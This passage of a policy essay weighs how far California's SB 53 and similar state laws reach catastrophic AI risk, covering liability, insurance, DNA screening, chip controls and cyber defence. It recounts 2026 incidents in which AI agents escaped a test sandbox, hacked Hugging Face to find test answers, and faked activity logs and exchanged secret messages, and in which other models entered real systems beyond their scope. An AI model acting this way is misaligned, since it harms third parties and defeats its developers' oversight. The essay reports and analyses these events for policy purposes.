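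In the example above, a policy covering $200 billion would cost about $200 million a year if the insurer charged only the expected loss. The precaution would cut that premium by $100 million, which is less than the precaution costs. For the savings to cover its cost, the policy would have to cover more than half a trillion dollars. Anthropic said in a securities filing on 10 November that even the entire insurance industry may be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident, according to Athrappully's account of the complaint. Trout has proposed that the government insure the losses private insurers won't, and charge developers a fee based on expert estimates of the risk. Those estimates would be very uncertain, but any fee that rises with the danger gives developers a better incentive than no fee.

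Gabriel Weil, the law professor who criticised Illinois's liability shield, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) for punitive damages when a developer's system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. He would also treat the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, so victims wouldn't have to prove fault, and require developers to carry insurance.

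Suppose the developer in the example has one such near miss every ten years on average, or 100 for every catastrophe. An award of $9.5 billion for each near miss would add $950 million to its expected yearly liability, bringing the total to $1 billion, the full expected harm. If the precaution halved the near misses too, it would save the company $500 million a year, and the company would buy it.

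Weil's proposal would create the right incentives, but it conflicts with the constitutional right to due process. If a near miss caused $10 million in actual damage, the award would be 950 times the loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional. At nine times the loss, the award would be $90 million. Four years later, the Court barred juries from punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the case. A legislature could try a statutory penalty instead, but it would have to survive the constitutional ban on excessive fines, and someone would also have to estimate how close each accident came to disaster.

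Neither proposal needs a rule about what a model may output. Insurers might still make developers restrict their models' answers, and a developer could object that the state was using the insurers as censors. This objection is weak if the state sets only the amount of cover and leaves the terms to the market.

### Screening DNA orders

Someone who gets perfect instructions for a virus from a chatbot still needs biological material. Companies that make DNA to order can screen each order against known pathogens and check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Screening works whether the instructions came from a closed model, a downloaded one or a small biological tool that falls below every state compute threshold. The First Amendment is hardly an obstacle, because the company is selling a physical substance.

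American law makes little use of screening. Under a 2024 federal framework, federally funded scientists were to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the White House science office to replace the framework within 90 days, but no replacement had appeared by the end of that year. As of early 2026, no federal law required every DNA company to screen. Around then, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require it.

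Voluntary screening has failed a serious test. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Current Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), Edison, Toner and Esvelt ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 providers, and 36 shipped them. AI can also make dangerous sequences harder to recognise. In *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign toxins and other harmful proteins, and screening software missed many of the redesigned versions. After updates, the software caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work.

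Even a good mandatory system for screening DNA orders would miss a foreign company that doesn't screen, a laboratory with its own DNA printer, or a terrorist who finds anthrax in soil. Nerve agents don't require DNA, so they need separate controls on chemicals.

### Cloud customers and chips

Identity checks by cloud companies, mentioned earlier as a control on open-weight models, would also apply to customers who rent hardware for training. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report some large training runs. The rule had not become final by the end of 2025, and it would not have covered American customers. The department does warn cloud companies that they may need a licence if they know a Chinese customer is training a model for weapons or military intelligence, but this does not cover companies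 that don't know the customer's purpose.

An identity check for everyone who rents more than a set amount of computing power would also cover the use of downloaded and modified models on that hardware, with little free-speech risk. It would make anonymous attacks harder and leave records for investigators. But a patient attacker could use a front company, rent abroad or run a model small enough for their own computer.

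Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China. It relaxed this policy in January 2026, when it began considering sales of some powerful chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case. Chip controls are much safer from a free-speech challenge than the order against Fable 5, because a chip is an ordinary physical export.

Chip controls can slow foreign developers that ignore American safety laws, but they don't stop efficient training, and the delay shrinks as training becomes more efficient. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first export rules. The Commerce Department banned sales of that chip to China a year after issuing those rules. Chip controls also place no limit on American developers, and they can't withdraw model weights that are already public.

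### Stronger cyber defence

A hospital with current software, separate backups and good monitoring is harder to attack, whether the attacker is a person, a hosted model or an open model running on a laptop. Such defenses are the only control discussed here that would still help if an agent escaped from a developer that had followed every rule.

American cybersecurity duties vary by industry. Federal rules require hospitals to protect electronic patient records, and New York regulates the cybersecurity of banks and insurers. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI models, cybersecurity and reactions from the Trump administration* reports that on 21 May 2026 New York's financial regulator warned these firms to prepare for frontier models that find software flaws quickly. Water systems have weaker protection. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to make states check water systems' cybersecurity,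 but it withdrew the requirement after three states and two water associations sued. They challenged the agency's authority and procedure and raised no free-speech objections.

In an August 2026 letter, described in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic called for faster work on cyber defences. They asked every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses and governments to pay for more defence, and said frontier developers should give defenders their most capable models during major incidents. The letter is not binding, and a small water company may know what to fix but lack the money or staff to do it, so subsidies would probably help more than another advisory letter.

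### Which instrument fills which gap

| Instrument | Gap it fills | Gap it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence and product liability | Developers below the compute and revenue thresholds; careless conduct that followed every required procedure | Losses beyond the developer's assets; untraceable harm; most claims based on a model's words |
| Nuisance suits for an injunction | Danger before a catastrophe, including from models in development | Uncertain legal basis; developers outside the case; published weights |
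| Compulsory insurance | Developers too poor to pay for the harm they cause | Losses too large to insure; foreign and anonymous publishers |
| Punitive damages for near misses | Weak incentives before a rare catastrophe | Due process limits; dangers that give no smaller warning |
| DNA synthesis screening | Pathogen designs from any model, including open and specialised ones | Providers that don't screen; DNA printers; natural samples; chemical weapons |
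| Cloud identity checks | Anonymous use of large open or modified models | Small models; front companies; foreign cloud services |
| Chip export controls | Foreign developers beyond the reach of state law | American developers; smuggled chips; efficient training; published weights |
| Cyber defence | Attacks by any model or person, including escaped agents | Biological and chemical weapons; organisations that can't afford repairs |

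## How much of the catastrophic risk do the cautious laws still reach?

Nobody has measured what share of catastrophic risk the California, New York and Illinois laws cover. That would require figures, which don't exist, for how likely each route to a catastrophe is, how likely each is to involve a covered developer, and how much the laws' duties lower the danger.

A law can apply to a developer without making it much safer. If covered developers account for 80 percent of the risk and the laws' duties reduce the risk from those developers by a tenth, the laws remove only 8 percent of the total.

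Without a measurement, we have to rely on rougher evidence, including how much of the strongest AI belongs to covered developers, how soon other developers catch up, and what effect SB 53 had when things went wrong in 2026.

### Who holds the frontier?

Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The law almost certainly covers xAI too. Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* says xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Brookings is therefore wrong that no current model meets the threshold. SpaceX's revenue counts toward the revenue test, so xAI's own sales hardly matter. New York and Illinois use the same tests, so their laws will apply to the same companies from January 2027.

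Covered developers have all of the very best models on the Artificial Analysis index. But if the frontier includes any model with at least three-quarters of the top score, it also includes open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai and Moonshot, which California can't realistically police. The index measures general ability, so it can't show whether a given danger begins at the top score or well below it.

The case for a narrow law is that new dangers appear first in a few large companies, because only they can afford the biggest training runs, so a state that watches those companies should see each danger early. SB 53's findings express the same aim of warning the public about harms from the "very most advanced" systems without burdening smaller companies. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* adds that disclosure leaves room for experiment and lets the state build rules around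 demonstrated risks. Maldonado warns that covering a couple of hundred models would impose costs on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk, and would make it harder to give exceptional models special attention.

Recent experience with hacking supports this argument. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats policy at Anthropic, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the company's models had scored close to zero on its hacking tests two years earlier (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). By April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The break-ins that companies disclosed over the summer also came from large developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta).

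But those are the incidents that companies chose to disclose. Jonathan Snow, of California's Office of Emergency Services, told the hearing that the state had learned of them from voluntary public statements rather than mandatory reports. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, written in July, points out that other developers' silence doesn't mean they have had no similar accidents. The incidents may seem concentrated at certain companies partly because those companies are more open about them.

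Guru also gave reasons to doubt that watching only frontier models is enough. One of the models in Anthropic's own break-ins was not a frontier model, and she asked whether the threshold should be lower. She also described attackers who split an operation into small steps, using open-weight models for the simple ones and a frontier model for the rest, so that the frontier developer sees only fragments of the attack. Anthropic competes with open developers and may want stricter rules for them, but its admission about its own smaller model is harder to dismiss.

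Reason Foundation concedes that a fixed threshold will eventually miss powerful models that needed less compute. The concentration argument is convincing about where a danger first appears, but much less so about where it will be a year later.

### How long before others catch up?

If a dangerous capability appears in a covered model several months before it appears in an uncovered one, the law has those months to reduce the risk. An example can start with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, according to the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Anthropic at first gave access only to selected organisations, and Guru said that about 50 of them found more than 10,000 serious software flaws in the first month.

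Open models are four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, so one would match Mythos Preview between early August and early November. After the month of searching, defenders would have three to six months to make repairs. If they fixed 1,500 flaws a month (an invented figure), they would fix 4,500 to 9,000 of the 10,000. An attacker with a free model could then look for the remaining 1,000 to 5,500. With two more months of warning, defenders would have fixed 7,500 in the worse case and all 10,000 in the better one.

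Real repairs may go more slowly. Guru, who used to work at the federal cybersecurity agency, said that AI is now good at writing patches, but that installing them in old systems takes a long time and normally means shutting the business down temporarily. Meanwhile, attackers went from taking about two months on average to exploit a new flaw in 2018 to about five days in 2023, according to figures she attributed to the security company Mandiant.

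Attackers will get the capability early unless the developer protects the model's weights and stops customers from misusing it. Even if the developer does both, the delay before attackers get the capability helps only if someone warns hospitals and water companies, and they have the money and staff to act on the warning. For biological risks, DNA synthesis companies could update their screening software within a few months, but stockpiling vaccines would take much longer.

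California's SB 53 does little to help here. Most of a four-month lead could pass before a developer's next quarterly summary of in-house risks reached the state. The law lets officials forward incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and state agencies, but it gives no such permission for the in-house summaries, which only staff with a specific need to know may see. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) criticises state laws that restrict sharing in this way, because assessments of unreleased models are perhaps the most likely to matter for national security.

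The interval would also exist without the law. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview voluntarily, so the repairs that followed can't be credited to SB 53. By the time Governor Newsom announced a state programme for AI cyber defence, on the day of the August hearing, four months had passed since Anthropic's announcement, and the interval had already ended on the shorter estimate of the lag.

Another weakness of measuring time this way is that the estimated lag is an average across tests, and a thief who copied the weights could eliminate it. The lag also doesn't help when a model causes harm inside the company that built it, before anyone else has a similar model.

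### Four events from 2026

Only SB 53 was in force during these events, but the New York and Illinois laws share its definition of a critical safety incident, so applying them would not have changed which events counted.

| Event | Did SB 53 apply to the developer? | Was it a critical safety incident? | What did the law then require? | Would any duty have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, July | Yes | The state says no; later evidence makes it arguable | Compliance with OpenAI's own framework; a report within 15 days if the attack qualifies | Only if the framework promised tighter controls and OpenAI kept the promise |
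| Claude models break into three organisations, disclosed 30 July | Yes, but one model was not a frontier model | Almost certainly not | Compliance with Anthropic's own framework | Probably not |
| Access to Australia's Medicare portal, June | Yes, if a large frontier developer ran the system | Not on the known facts | No notice to Australia | Probably not |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Yes | No | Any review that OpenAI's framework promised before release | OpenAI held the model back itself; the law sets no safety test for release |

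In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The test environment had no direct internet access. According to KQED, the models found a previously unknown flaw in the service that fetched software for them, used it to get online, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. The State Assembly's background paper quotes a Politico report of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July.

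Because the attack caused no injury and only limited damage, it could count as a critical safety incident only under the act's category for models that deceive their developer. The act's exclusion for evaluations applies only to that category, and only to tests designed to elicit deception. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so KQED overstates the exclusion when it says that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

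Snow told the August hearing that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold. In July, Arnold and Llerena had also doubted that OpenAI had to report it, partly because nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, the evaluation group METR published evidence that they had. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes secret messages between agents and faked entries in their activity logs.

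METR's findings make deception much easier to show. The state would still have to argue that the attack demonstrated a materially greater risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, even though it hurt nobody. The state could point out that hundreds of agents coordinated a real break-in without human direction. An official could now reasonably decide the question either way, so Snow's answer shouldn't be treated as final.

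A mandatory report would have added very little, though. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and told the public on 21 July, and a report would not have been due until 4 August. SB 53's reporting form covers only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model in-house.

An earlier warning would have been far more useful. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. SB 53 didn't require a report then either, unless someone had been injured or the activity met the deception test. But a safety employee who saw a serious danger in the activity could have warned the attorney general under the act's whistleblower rules.

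SB 53 may still have applied through OpenAI's own safety framework, which has to cover models used in-house. If OpenAI promised to investigate warnings like those in May and didn't, the attorney general could seek a penalty. Outsiders can't easily settle such claims. When a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, OpenAI disputed the claim, and Fortune (2026) reports that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

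On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under older laws over the Hugging Face attack. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accused the company of creating a public nuisance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta as saying that the attack was one of 80 known incidents, and OpenAI as replying that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. Neither article mentions a claim under SB 53. The act leaves other legal remedies intact, so its narrow definitions don't prevent the state from suing, but this suit came four months after the attack.

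The narrow definition of an incident was deliberate. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to SB 53 limited some categories to incidents that result in harm. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Leaving out a stolen laptop is sensible, but leaving out an attack by a company's own models on a third party is much less so.

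State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the attack. He is probably right that the developer would have had to report it, because the bill's safety incidents included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It is less clear whether the bill would have prevented the attack. A yearly audit might have found the weak test environment, but the shutdown requirement would have helped only after someone noticed the escape.

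OpenAI now wants California to strengthen SB 53, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It asks for mandatory monitoring of models in training or testing, to catch conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wants stronger protections against models that circumvent the developer's own security. Both duties would address the July incident much more directly than SB 53 does, without limiting what a model may say.

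After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems. Guru told the hearing that an outside evaluator had left the test connected to the internet, although Claude had been told it had no access. Claude therefore did not have to break out of the test environment. The organisations had names similar to those of the fictional targets. Guru said Claude noticed that it was online but believed it was still in the exercise.

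Nobody was hurt and nothing suggests that Claude deceived Anthropic, so SB 53 required no report. The model outside the frontier definition wouldn't have triggered a report even if it had injured someone, because the act only encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models. Some of the frontier models' break-ins dated from April, but the reporting deadline starts only when the company discovers the incident, so a company that doesn't review its logs has nothing to report. A basic requirement to cut test systems off from the internet, and to check that contractors have done so, would probably have prevented all three.

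The Medicare incident took even longer to report. In June, an AI system gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government received a report on 10 September, at least 72 days later. Even if the access had counted as a critical safety incident, the ordinary report would have gone to California's emergency office. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to tell the victim, and it doesn't list foreign governments among those to whom California may forward a report. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger wouldn't necessarily cover access to a portal.

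GPT-6.1 Astra is the only one of the four cases in which the developer acted before anyone outside the company was affected. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had dropped the model's planned October release after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in the company's tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

SB 53 may have helped a little in the decision to shelve Astra, because it requires OpenAI to follow the release review described in its own framework. If the framework ruled out releasing a model with this problem, the law made a voluntary promise enforceable. But OpenAI already had strong reasons to be careful, since it was facing a state investigation and public anger over Hugging Face. Astra also remains inside the company, and the July attack involved an unreleased model too. SB 53 requires a public risk assessment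 only when a developer deploys a model, so shelving Astra also meant that OpenAI did not have to report its test findings to the public.

The four events are fairly strong evidence about SB 53's duties, because the law applied to OpenAI and Anthropic throughout and let both companies decide how securely to run their tests. But four events are a small sample, none was a catastrophe, and we know about them because somebody disclosed them.

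### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

None of the four events involved a person using a model to do harm. Guru described a case of this kind of misuse from September 2025, in which Anthropic found a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to spy on about 30 organisations. The model did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic detected the campaign, shut it down and notified the victims, which it could do because the model ran on its own systems. SB 53 wasn't in force yet, but even today it would require a report only if such a campaign caused injury or catastrophic damage.

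The laws cover misuse best when a capability is new. Suppose a model's help with a pathogen stays dangerous for five years and covered developers have a seven-month lead. They would be the only source of that help for about 12 percent of the period, or about 7 percent with a four-month lead. Covered models would still be dangerous after that, but an attacker whom a covered developer turned away could download another model. Most of the long-term misuse risk from biological weapons may therefore lie outside these laws. Cyber misuse is more mixed, since defenders can fix many of the flaws that an older model can find.

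Accidents are spread more evenly across companies. The largest developers run the most powerful agents and the most dangerous tests, so SB 53 applies to many of the companies where a serious accident could start. But Anthropic's break-ins also involved an outside contractor and a smaller model. As more businesses run their own agents, more accidents will happen at companies that have never trained a frontier model and have no duties under these laws.

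The concentration argument is strongest for loss of control. The systems most likely to escape their developers' control are probably the newest and most capable ones, which for their first months exist only inside a few covered companies. Less careful developers may build similar systems later, but a law that made the leading companies safer would at least address the first and least understood cases.

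Yet here SB 53 mostly leaves developers to choose their own controls. Arnold and Llerena would make loss of control and the theft of model weights reportable even when nobody is hurt. That would be an easy improvement with little free-speech risk, but officials would still need some way to act on the reports. The legislators who wrote the three laws apparently also think more is needed. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* reports that they have asked the companies to agree on a safety pact among themselves.

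Newsom has also returned to an idea from SB 1047, which he vetoed. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that he signed an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents. Such a switch is useful only if someone knows when to use it, and in July Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test.
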